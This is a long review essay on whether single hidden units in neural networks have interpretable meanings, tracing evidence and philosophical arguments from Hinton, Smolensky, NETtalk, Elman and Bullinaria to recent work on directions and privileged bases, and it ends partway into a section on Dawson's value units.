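# Whether Individual Hidden Units in Neural Networks Carry Interpretable Meaning: The Evidence from 1986 to 2026

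## What it would mean for a single hidden unit to carry meaning

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit's current number is called its activation, and each connection between units has a weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Usually, a unit adds up its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One popular function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The designers decide what the input and output units stand for, such as a pixel, a letter or the label "dog", but no one decides what the units in between stand for. These are called hidden units, or neurons in the later literature. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and the hidden units come to compute whatever helps produce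 those outputs.

Researchers have long asked whether a single hidden unit means anything that a person could put into words. Connectionists, who promoted networks as models of human thought in the 1980s, held that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units and that a single unit does not have a meaning the way a word does. Since 1986, researchers have tested this view on trained networks, at first very small ones and recently large language models. Much of their disagreement is about what the connectionist view was and what would count as a unit having a meaning.

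### Local, distributed and coarse codes

*Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), describes two ways a network can represent items. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, such as one for cats and another for dogs. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

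Local codes are attractive because anyone can read them. Hinton and colleagues defended distributed codes largely on grounds of efficiency, and their clearest example is encoding the position of a dot on a square. A local code divides the square into small separate zones, with one unit for each. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, and placing the dot twice as accurately takes four hundred. Coarse coding instead uses large overlapping circles, scattered at random. The dot turns on every unit whose circle contains it, and the overlap of those circles gives its position precisely. The set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. Larger circles mean more edges to cross, so they locate the dot more accurately, contrary to what most people expect. With n units whose zones have radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1). Doubling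 the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a plane and multiplies it by 32 for a feature with six dimensions.

This scheme cannot distinguish one arrangement of dots from another when many dots crowd together, because each circle then contains several of them. Neighbouring points also turn on nearly the same units, so the scheme suits only tasks in which neighbours should have similar effects on the rest of the network.

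A unit in such a code has a vague meaning, such as "the dot is somewhere in this circle". For words, a unit can stand for a set, such as all the four-letter words with a certain beginning, and the active units together pick out the one word that belongs to all their sets. Hinton and colleagues calculated how often this would produce a wrong element of meaning. In their calculation, each active unit supports every element of meaning that occurs in any word of its set, and an element comes on only if all the active units support it. If a given element occurs in a proportion p of word meanings, each unit covers w words and each word turns on u units, the chance that a wrong element comes on is (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u. With p at 1 per cent, w at 20 and u at 10, the chance is about 2.5 in a hundred million.

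They also trained a small network on a task of this kind. It had 30 units for letters, 20 hidden units and 30 units for elements of meaning, and it learned 20 three-letter strings to which they had assigned random meanings. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Removing any one hidden unit typically raised the error rate a little for several words, whereas in a local code it would have wiped out one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

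The word-set units in the calculation are fully interpretable because a simple rule defines each set. So a distributed code can't have a unit for the word "cat", but it can have units whose meaning we can state. The definition leaves open whether training produces such units.

### Smolensky's question and his two hypotheses

Smolensky (1988) asked in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, "What does a unit's value mean?" The most straightforward answer is that it means the sort of thing a word means. He called this the conceptual unit hypothesis and rejected it.

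Smolensky's reason is a trade-off between complex meanings and complex operations. Traditional AI programs use symbols with simple meanings, roughly those of words, and get their power from complicated operations on those symbols. A network has only simple operations, namely weighted sums and a nonlinearity. If its units also had simple meanings, and its weights recorded how strongly one concept goes with another, then activation spreading along the links might account for how fast people name words, but not for how they answer questions or judge grammar. Smolensky therefore put the complexity into the meanings. Under his subconceptual unit hypothesis, the things that have the meanings of conscious concepts are "complex patterns of activity over many units", and each unit participates in many such patterns. The activity of one unit is then a subsymbol, a constituent of what a symbolic theory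 would treat as a single symbol.

Smolensky denied only that units have the semantics of the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. In his summary, the numerical variables of a network correspond to fine-grained features below that level. His example is a model of how English verbs form the past tense, in which the word "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Such a feature has a meaning that a phonetician can read. Smolensky even judged that, for the time being, the semantics of network units were closer to the conceptual level than to anything known about neurons.

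The example is limited as evidence about hidden units because the modellers chose those features themselves, for the input and the output. Smolensky had no general account of the features that hidden units acquire in training, and he listed finding one among the main tasks of the field. He also said that he was formulating hypotheses, not arguing that they were true, and he expected that a substantial empirical assessment of the approach was at least a decade away. He did not draw a sharp line between a concept and a fine-grained feature. In a network that labels photographs by animal, a hidden unit for dogs would count against his view, but a unit for floppy ears is harder to classify because people consciously use floppy ears to describe dogs.

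### Three claims about single units

The sentence "single units do not carry meaning" can mean at least three things, and later writers often switch from one meaning to another. The division below is this report's own and does not come from any participant in the debate.

The typical-unit claim is that most hidden units have no single interpretation. The every-unit claim is that no hidden unit has a single interpretation that holds across contexts. The joint-use claim is that even an interpretable unit affects behaviour only in combination with others.

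Each claim requires different evidence. Finding one hidden unit that responds only to dogs, on every input tried, refutes the every-unit claim but barely affects the typical-unit claim, which requires a count over a whole layer or a fair sample of one. If nine out of ten units in a layer defy description, that supports the typical-unit claim, though the layer could still contain a few excellent dog detectors. The joint-use claim is independent of both and could hold even if every hidden unit had a readable meaning. It would hold, for example, in a network built from Hinton and colleagues' word sets, because no single set determines a word. Testing the joint-use claim requires intervening on the units and observing the output.

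Smolensky's hypothesis clearly includes the joint-use claim. Because he allowed no exceptions, it also includes a version of the every-unit claim, but that version covers only word-like meanings. A hidden unit with a clear and constant subconceptual meaning would be consistent with his hypothesis, although it would refute the every-unit claim as worded above.

### Responding to a thing and representing it

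Suppose a hidden unit responds only to dogs. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argued that this kind of fact does not make a state a representation in any useful sense. He was criticizing what he calls the receptor notion, the view that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, gives a standard example of this view, the habit of saying that hidden layers represent concepts because they respond differently to different concepts.

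If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, too many things count as representations. The firing pin of a gun reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and rust reliably forms where there is water and oxygen, yet no one explains guns or rust in terms of representations. Grush (2008), in a review that shares the title *Representation Reconsidered* with the book containing Ramsey's chapter, uses Ramsey's term "job description challenge" for the demand that calling something a representation explain more than describing its causes does. On this view, a dog unit is one more link in a causal chain from pixels to label. The philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to repair the receptor notion by requiring that the system also use the state to produce behaviour. Ramsey rejected this repair too, and the firing pin shows why someone might, since the gun uses the pin to fire.

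One reply, *Representation Re-construed*, keeps the receptor notion but adds the condition that people ascribe such representations only to systems they see as having goals and behaviour, which excludes guns. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, attacked the contrast Ramsey relied on. Ramsey accepted internal models, structures that mirror the structure of some external system, as real representations, but Morgan argued that anything meeting the conditions for such a model also meets those for a receptor, and vice versa. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* proposes something closer to an experiment, which is to change the information a state carries without changing its causal role and see whether the behaviour suffers. This last reply is the most helpful for hidden units, because anyone can run the test on a network by giving a unit the activation it had on another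 input. The unit still acts on the next layer through the same weights, and with a value it really takes, but that value no longer corresponds to the current input.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding gives three workable criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding explicitly presents these as elements that most philosophical theories share, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They don't fully answer Ramsey, who thinks that information and use together are still too little, but they are much stricter than requiring only a reliable response.

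Harding holds that the whole set of activations a component takes over a task's inputs carries the content. A single activation carries no information on its own, because information depends on how values vary with inputs. For a single unit, the claim that unit 17 means "dog" is a claim about how its activation varies over thousands of pictures, and a reading of 4.2 on one picture means nothing without the readings on the others.

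### Selectivity, use and error

A researcher can test a single unit against Harding's criteria. The test for the information criterion is selectivity, or how well the unit's activation separates inputs of one kind from all others. Measuring selectivity requires both precision, the share of the unit's strong responses that are to instances of the proposed concept, and recall, the share of the concept's instances to which the unit responds strongly.

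Take an invented set of 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show dogs, and three invented units.

| Unit | Strong responses | Of which dogs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 120 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| C | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 95% |

Unit B looks flawless to someone who checks only the ten pictures that excite it most, but it misses 190 dogs out of 200. Unit C catches almost every dog, but four fifths of its strong responses are to something else. Its precision is still more than nine times the 2 per cent expected by chance, so it carries plenty of information about dogs, but it is not a dog detector. These figures also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for a strong response. Raising it usually improves precision and lowers recall. Nor do the figures show which other things a unit responds to. If the 30 non-dogs that excite unit A are wolves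 and foxes, "dog" is nearly the right label, but if they are cars, that would suggest the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input.

A hidden unit's selectivity for a feature shows only that its activations contain information about that feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between forming a representation, which means that the feature can be decoded from the activations, and using it to produce the output, which decoding alone cannot show. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point about statistical dependence in general, noting that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having a state that represents it.

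The traditional test of use is ablation, which means silencing a unit to see what the network can no longer do. Smolensky mentioned such damage studies on NETtalk, a network that turns text into speech. If silencing unit A makes the network worse at recognizing dogs but not ships, the network was using what the unit carried. Results are often harder to interpret. If nothing changes, other units that carry the same information may have made up for the loss. A change in performance may also come from losing other information that the unit carried. Harding regards this second problem as one of the main difficulties with testing use, because the intervention should remove information about one property and leave the activations otherwise unchanged, but the same activations may bear on many properties. Silencing a unit removes everything it carries. Giving it its activation from another input,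 as above, is gentler. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a family of such methods, called interchange interventions.

It can also be unclear whether an activation is an error. If the 30 non-dogs that activate unit A are wolves, either the unit means "dog" and is wrong 30 times, or it means "dog or wolf" and is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and their usual example is a cell in the frog's brain that responds equally to flies and small pellets. Precision cannot settle which meaning is right, but what the rest of the network does can help. For Harding, an activation is incorrect when it leads the later stages to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. If the network then labels the wolves "dog", the activation can be counted as an error in this sense. If it labels them "wolf",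 and ablating the unit impairs that label too, the broader meaning seems more plausible.

Geiger and colleagues accept this test but concede that it depends on a choice between descriptions. For any network that makes a mistake, there is a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake and that the network follows perfectly, so an observer finds an error only by preferring the simpler description. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the test altogether, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The test still seems worth keeping for single units, if only because without it a researcher can rescue any proposed meaning by broadening it until it fits.

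### Rotation, directions and the privileged basis

A unit might pass all of these tests and still be nothing special. Suppose a layer of two hidden units carries two features, fur and wheels. In the readable version, the first unit is 1 when there is fur and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when there are wheels and 0 otherwise. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees turns the first unit into 0.71 × (fur − wheels) and the second into 0.71 × (fur + wheels).

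| Picture | Original units | Rotated units | Rotated, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fur only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Wheels only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

The rotation loses no information, because the four cases remain distinct. The distance between "fur only" and "wheels only" is still 1.41. But each unit now mixes both features. The second unit has the same value for "fur only" as for "wheels only", and the first is zero both when the picture shows neither feature and when it shows both. Someone who examined the units one at a time would call them uninterpretable. The next layer can still recover the fur feature by adding 0.71 times the first unit to 0.71 times the second, which gives 1 whenever there is fur and 0 whenever there is none.

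That weighted combination is a direction in the space of the layer's activations. A single unit is also a direction, the special case with only one nonzero weight. Asking whether units carry meaning therefore means asking which directions do, and why the directions along the units' axes should be among them.

The last column suggests a reason. If the layer applies ReLU, the original code stays the same because it contains no negative numbers, but in the rotated code "wheels only" moves to (0, 0.71). That is half as far from "fur only" as before, and no weighted sum of the two units now gives 1 whenever there is fur and 0 whenever there is none. Because ReLU acts on each unit's axis separately, it matters which features lie along the axes. A set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions is called a privileged basis.

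Not every part of a network has a privileged basis, meaning axes that stand out from random directions. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the layers read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time, so in theory its axes should not stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in practice they do. They provisionally attribute this to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, because it rescales each coordinate separately. McCann (2026), however, found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by what amounts to a random rotation. A single rotation matrix, fitted to one batch of activations, was enough to transfer learned features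 from one model to the other. The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither gives good reason to expect coordinate 300 of one model's residual stream to mean the same thing as coordinate 300 of another's. Hidden units that follow a nonlinearity are better candidates for carrying meaning individually.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the things that carry content in a network are not generally individual neurons. They discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists had proposed an obvious algorithm for this task, which checks each pair and then compares the two answers. Earlier work by Geiger and others could not match these two intermediate answers to any sets of hidden units in the trained network, but the answers could be found after the hidden layer was rotated.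 Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, warns against expecting a single account of what carries content, since one network may contain several kinds of things that do so.

The remaining test compares units with random directions in the same layer. A researcher draws a set of weights at random, computes the weighted sum of the layer's activations for every input, and scores the result for precision and recall as if it were a unit. Repeating this many times shows how interpretable an arbitrary direction in that layer tends to be. If the units score no better, then any meaning the researcher has found in unit 17 is a property of the layer, since almost any other direction would have been as interpretable.

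## Family trees and NETtalk: the first readings of hidden units, 1986–1994

Connectionists were the first to look closely at what trained hidden units respond to. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described back-propagation, the method by which nearly all later networks learn. It starts from the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributes to it, and changes every weight a little to reduce it. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that hidden units trained this way "come to represent important features of the task domain". One of their examples was a network that learned two family trees.

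### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986) gave a longer account of this network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. The two families, one English and one Italian, have 12 members each and the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees use 12 relationships, such as father, niece and aunt, and together contain 104 facts. The network receives a person and a relationship and must turn on the output units for everyone who fits. For "Colin" and "aunt", these are the units for both of Colin's aunts.

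Each of the 24 people has one input unit, and so does each relationship. This local code makes all pairs of people equally similar, so the network has to learn who resembles whom from the facts alone. The 24 person units connect to six hidden units, too few to give each person its own. The relationship units connect to another six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 hidden units, followed by a layer of six, which connects to the 24 output units.

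Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times, and it learned all 100. He did this twice, from different random starting weights, and tested each network on the four facts he had left out. One got all four right and the other got three.

The six hidden units that receive the person input are easy to interpret because only one person's input unit is on at a time. A hidden unit's activation then depends only on the weight from that person's unit and a constant, so its 24 weights show how it responds to each person. Three of the units encoded features that were not explicitly given to the network. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

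None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He thought this was probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same aunts, so the network can find them without using Colin's or Charlotte's sex. One of the six units that received the relationship predicted only the sex of the answer.

Hinton's paper was about distributed representations, but it reported single units with readable meanings. The definition that he and his colleagues gave in the same year allows such units. He also gave a reason to expect them. Suppose a unit in a later layer comes on whenever the person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age. It can then support every old candidate for the answer, so one rule covers many facts. This rule is easier to build if an earlier unit is active for old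 people than if each person has a random pattern. Training therefore somewhat favors units for features that appear in useful rules.

Hinton was cautious about calling this meaning. He proposed that one could list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that it means "old". Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and a good representation is a collection of divisions that make the regularities easy to express. He admitted this is an idealization, because units can take intermediate values, as unit 2 does for the middle generation.

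Unit 1 is a plausible counterexample to the claim about every unit, since its interpretation seems to hold for every input the network can receive. People also consciously use nationality and generation to describe families, so these units are hard to reconcile with Smolensky's hypothesis as well. The evidence better supports the claim that units are used jointly. Knowing that someone is English and in the youngest generation still leaves two candidates, and the network can't answer without also knowing the relationship.

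The example is a favourable case for interpretation, though. It used only 24 people and perfectly regular trees, and Hinton labelled just three of the six units. He also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update so that only useful weights stayed large, explicitly to make the weights easier to interpret. This weight decay sometimes made single units harder to interpret. Two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than one full weight, so two units occasionally shared a job that one could have done. Piercey and Dawson later trained their own kinship network, but the more immediate question was whether anyone could interpret a network with many more units.

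### Eighty hidden units in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tried to interpret the hidden units of NETtalk. The network sees seven letters of text at a time and must give the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. The network also has 80 hidden units and 26 output units, of which 21 stand for features of articulation, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. It has 18,629 adjustable weights.

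The version they analysed had learned to give the correct phoneme, or speech sound, for 95 per cent of the letters in 1,000 common English words. A network without hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent on the same words, so the hidden layer accounts for a good part of the performance.

Each input strongly activated about 20 per cent of the hidden units, or about 16 of 80, and left most of the others nearly silent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the code was neither local, with only a few units active, nor "holographic", with every unit contributing. They could see without statistics that many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds, or letter-sound pairings. A few units could be interpreted unambiguously, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

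This is the earliest evidence in this report for the typical-unit claim, and it is fairly weak, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not say how many units they could interpret and because "more than one regularity" covers very different cases. A unit that responds to the letter c before e and before i has one simple interpretation, but a unit that responds to silent letters and to the sound "m" might not. The vowel unit is another candidate counterexample to the every-unit claim. If it responded only to vowels, its precision was high, but they gave no figure for its recall, so it may have missed many vowels.

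They also concluded that no single unit was essential. In the damage experiment they described, they added random amounts to all the weights at once, and performance fell only gradually as the amounts grew. This shows that the network tolerates noise, but ablating the units one at a time would test more directly whether any of them is essential.

### How the cluster analysis worked

Sejnowski and Rosenberg mainly compared whole patterns of activation. They listed the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as c pronounced "k" and c pronounced "s". For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activation over all the places where that correspondence occurred. This gave each correspondence a list of 80 numbers, one per hidden unit, which can be treated as a point in an 80-dimensional space.

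They then measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between every two points. The clustering procedure joins the closest two points into a group, then the next closest two points or groups, and so on until everything is in one group. They used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The result is a tree whose lowest branches join the most similar correspondences.

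In an invented example, a layer has two hidden units, and four correspondences have average activations of (0.9, 0.1) for a, (0.8, 0.3) for e, (0.1, 0.7) for t and (0.2, 0.8) for d. The procedure first joins t and d, which are 0.14 apart, and then a and e, which are 0.22 apart. Finally, it joins the two pairs at a distance of 1.0, the distance from a to t.

In NETtalk, the last step of the clustering joined a group containing all the vowels to a group containing all the consonants. Within the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter. The consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. But they could not find units with the same function in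 different networks.

### Why distances cannot identify a meaningful unit

The agreement between the three trees may suggest that the patterns carry meaning, but it is not evidence that individual units lack it. The method relies on distances, which do not depend on the directions of the units' axes, so it could not have detected meaning in individual units.

Let x and y be two of the 79 points, and let R be a rotation of the 80-dimensional space. After the rotation, the squared distance between them is (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y). This equals the original squared distance because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. Averaging the patterns doesn't change this, since the average of the rotated patterns is the rotated average. In the invented example, the merges would still happen at 0.14, 0.22 and 1.0.

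Suppose one layer has a perfect vowel unit, and a second layer has the same activations, rotated so that every unit is mixed with every other, as in the earlier fur-and-wheels example. The two layers produce identical trees, although a reader could interpret a unit in the first and perhaps none in the second. The tree is therefore not evidence for or against meaningful single units.

This also makes the method useful. Renumbering the units leaves every distance unchanged, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg could compare three networks without deciding which unit in one corresponded to which unit in another. *How Can I Know What You Think?*, a later study of networks trained on the same categorization task, argues that distances are the correct way to compare representations. Methods based on geometry are still common, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, one of them has become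 the standard in machine learning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, includes an example in which two layers look much more alike after one is rotated by 90 degrees. That rotation is harmless when comparing what two layers encode, but it removes the information needed to tell whether a particular unit means anything.

### Rosenberg's factor analysis

Another problem is that the hidden layer's organization could have come from NETtalk's output code, which the experimenters had chosen. The output units stood for articulatory features, so similar sounds already shared output units. *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, a critique of NETtalk, argues more broadly that this kind of model applies new techniques within a symbolic approach.

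Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, largely removed this problem by training a version with one output unit per phoneme. The new network, which also had 80 hidden units, got 90 per cent of the phonemes right on 1,000 words outside its training set. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes, calculated the correlation between each pair of averages, and clustered the results. Vowels and consonants separated again, with two exceptions.

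Below that level, the organization was almost the reverse of the earlier one. Vowels now grouped by how the mouth produces them, first by whether the tongue is at the front or the back and then by its height. Consonants grouped by their usual letter, so the sounds that t can stand for ended up together. The two analyses differ in the output code and in what the researchers averaged over, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal. Either way, the finer branches of these trees depend on the researchers' choices.

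Rosenberg then carried out a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a larger set of variables, here ten simple vowels. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variance, and he interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness of the tongue. The three factors predicted the textbook values for tongue position and height with a correlation of 0.96 for each. With only ten vowels, three arbitrary factors would reach roughly 0.6 by chance, so 0.96 is still a strong result.

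Similar vowels tend to have similar spellings, and Rosenberg found that this was a simpler explanation for the result than the network having learned how mouths make vowels. He counted how often each vowel sound in the dictionary was spelled with each letter and ran the same kind of analysis on those percentages, with no network involved. Tongue position came out almost as well as before, with a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation for height was only 0.79, which was not statistically significant. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height might take information from several letters, in which case height is the part that the hidden layer had to compute.

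These results also provide little evidence about single units. The factors describe which vowels have similar patterns over the whole layer, and a factor for backness could come from one unit that tracks backness closely or from small differences across all 80. Rotations leave the distances between patterns unchanged, but some rotations change Rosenberg's correlations, because these subtract each pattern's average over the units. The correlations still stay the same under any rotation that preserves that average, and such a rotation can mix all 80 units.

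Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, questioned how much cluster analyses of hidden units show about the link between networks and symbolic descriptions. Rosenberg's dictionary check supports this concern by showing that structure in a hidden layer may come almost directly from simple statistics of the data.

### Contributions and principal components

In 1989, Sanger introduced a method that takes account of how the network uses each hidden unit. Shultz and Elman describe and extend it in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. Sanger defined a hidden unit's contribution to an output unit as the hidden unit's activation, times the weight connecting them, times the sign of the correct output. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one pushes it away. A highly active unit with a tiny weight to an output unit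 contributes almost nothing to that output, however selective the hidden unit is.

Sanger applied this method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of hidden unit, output unit and input. He then fixed one output unit at a time to see how much each hidden unit contributed to it, or one hidden unit at a time to see what it contributed across the outputs.

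Contributions, unlike distances, depend on the axes. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 1 and 0 and outgoing weights of 2 and 0. For an output that should be on, their contributions are 2 and 0. Rotating the layer and its outgoing weights by 45 degrees turns the activations into 0.71 and 0.71 and the weights into 1.41 and 1.41, so each unit now contributes 1, although the output still receives 2 in total. Contribution analysis can therefore detect a difference between single units and directions, which clustering cannot.

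Shultz and Elman analyzed contributions in networks that add hidden units during training as needed. In three networks that learned to compare the sum of two numbers with a third number, the hidden unit mainly distinguished "equal" from "unequal", so a single unit had a clear interpretation. In networks that learned a version of exclusive-or, which tests whether exactly one of two inputs is high, the hidden units separated the cases only in combination. Both tasks are tiny, but the different results suggest that whether a unit is interpretable depends partly on the task.

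Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, analyzed hidden activations along new axes rather than unit by unit. He trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. After each word, the network received a copy of its previous hidden activations, which served as a memory. Elman objected that clustering gives only an indirect picture and hides how the network moves from one state to the next, so he used principal component analysis. This method rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the activations vary most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

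The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two sentences had different values on this component throughout the relative clause, until the main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer needed. Other components distinguished nouns from verbs, and verbs that need an object from those that don't.

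Elman uses "distributed" to mean that the dimensions of interest "cut across, to some degree, the dimensions picked out by the hidden units", which is a stronger condition than Hinton's. The family-tree network meets Hinton's condition because it represents each person as a pattern over several units, but it does not meet Elman's for nationality, because unit 1 carried most of that information. Some of the later disagreement about whether distributed networks have readable units comes from using the same word for both ideas.

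Elman's components do not show that his network met the stronger condition. Rotating the activations rotates the components with them, so the analysis would find a direction for grammatical number whether that direction was spread over 70 units or lay along a single unit. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether one unit dominates the component's weights.

### Bullinaria's test of the methods

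Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, applied clustering, principal components and two other statistical methods to a network that resembled NETtalk but had 300 hidden units. The network had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words without error, so a good description of its hidden layer should have put every word in the right place.

Clustering averaged activations separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. With individual words, clustering failed on exceptions to the usual pronunciation, grouping "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", although the network pronounced all four correctly. The distances between points were also nearly equal, so small changes could alter the order in which clusters merged. Principal components did no better. The first three accounted for only about 24 per cent of the variance, so a plot of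 two or three of them left out most of the variation in the network's activity.

Bullinaria next searched for a direction that separated the long i of "pint" from the short i of "tint". He found one that separated 160 words perfectly, but he could also do this when he assigned the words to two groups at random. With 300 units and only 160 words, some direction nearly always separates any two groups. This matters for later work on directions because finding a direction that carries a feature proves little without a comparison to random groups.

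The method that worked used the network's own output weights. The weights from the 300 hidden units to the output unit for long i define a direction, and a word's position along it determines how strongly the network favours that sound. Exceptions such as "pint" fell on the correct side but close to the border. Combining the weights for long i with those for short i gives a direction that separates the two sounds. In a later chapter, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria measured the angle between this combined direction and the one found by the standard statistical search. The angle was 113 degrees, so the two directions had little in common. In a network with 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task, it was only 24 degrees.

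Network size also affects how much a single unit matters. Bullinaria used about ten times as many hidden units as the task needed, so that removing any one of them would have little effect. In a simpler model, also reported in the chapter, he counted the inputs for which removing one contribution would flip an output. The count fell from every input in the smallest networks that could do the task to none in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. The finding that no single unit is essential may therefore show only that a network has more units than it needs.

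### Do the stable properties lie in groups of units?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded from NETtalk that one should expect to find the properties networks have in common "at the level of functional groupings of cells" rather than at the level of single units. They placed these groupings between highly local and completely distributed representations, and suggested that the same might be true of the brain.

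The cluster analysis showed that three networks with different weights treated the same letter-to-sound correspondences as similar. But it grouped correspondences, not hidden units, and every distance used all 80 units, so the tree does not identify any set of 16 or 20 units that distinguishes vowels from consonants. The separate observation that about a fifth of the units were highly active at a time supports the idea of groups of intermediate size. Showing that a group of units has a function would require silencing it, finding that the network loses one distinction and keeps the others, and then finding a group with the same effect in another network.

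Rosenberg's dictionary check also weakens the inference that the three networks' trees agree because their hidden units are organized alike. If similar vowels have similar spellings, any network that learns to pronounce English is likely to place those vowels close together, whatever its individual units do. The trees may agree because the networks learned from the same words.

The failure to match units across networks is more relevant, although Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not say how they searched or how close the best matches came. Even a thorough search that found no matches would not settle what units mean within one network. A unit that responds only to vowels is a vowel unit in its own network, even if training from a different random start produces no such unit. A failed match does rule out using one set of unit labels for every NETtalk network. Only a unit-by-unit examination can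 show whether most of the 80 units in a single network have a readable meaning, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg offered little more than what they could see by eye.

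## Density plots of hidden units in networks that learned rules, 1992–2004

In the 1990s Michael Dawson and his colleagues at the University of Alberta recorded the activation of every hidden unit in trained networks on every training input, then asked what the inputs at each level of activation had in common. Pessimism about such networks was common at the time. Mozer and Smolensky had written in 1989 that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and McCloskey argued in 1991 that connectionist networks should not count as theories of human thought. Dawson and Medler (1996) quote both complaints in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*. Their group began by giving the units a different activation function.

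### Value units

Most networks of the period used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a unit's summed input x into an activation between 0 and 1. The usual version is 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − θ))), where θ is the input at which the activation is 0.5. Dawson and Schopflocher (1992) replaced the sigmoid with a Gaussian, or bell curve, e^(−π(x − µ)²), and called a unit that uses it a value unit. Its activation is 1 when x equals µ and falls towards 0 on either side.

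| Summed input, measured from θ or µ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid unit | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Value unit | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A sigmoid unit's activation rises with its total input and then levels off, whereas a value unit activates strongly only when its total input is close to a set value, µ. For example, a value unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and µ set to 1 has an activation of 1 when exactly one input is on and 0.04 when neither or both are. It therefore computes exclusive-or by itself, which no single sigmoid unit can do.

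*Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, a chapter of Dawson's 2018 book on networks and tonal music, credits value units with faster learning on many problems and with needing fewer hidden units on complex ones. The chapter's main reason for using them is that they are easier to interpret, because each is tuned to particular combinations of input features. The group had therefore chosen an architecture that favours readable hidden units, rather than examining whatever units ordinary training produces.

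### Reading a network band by band

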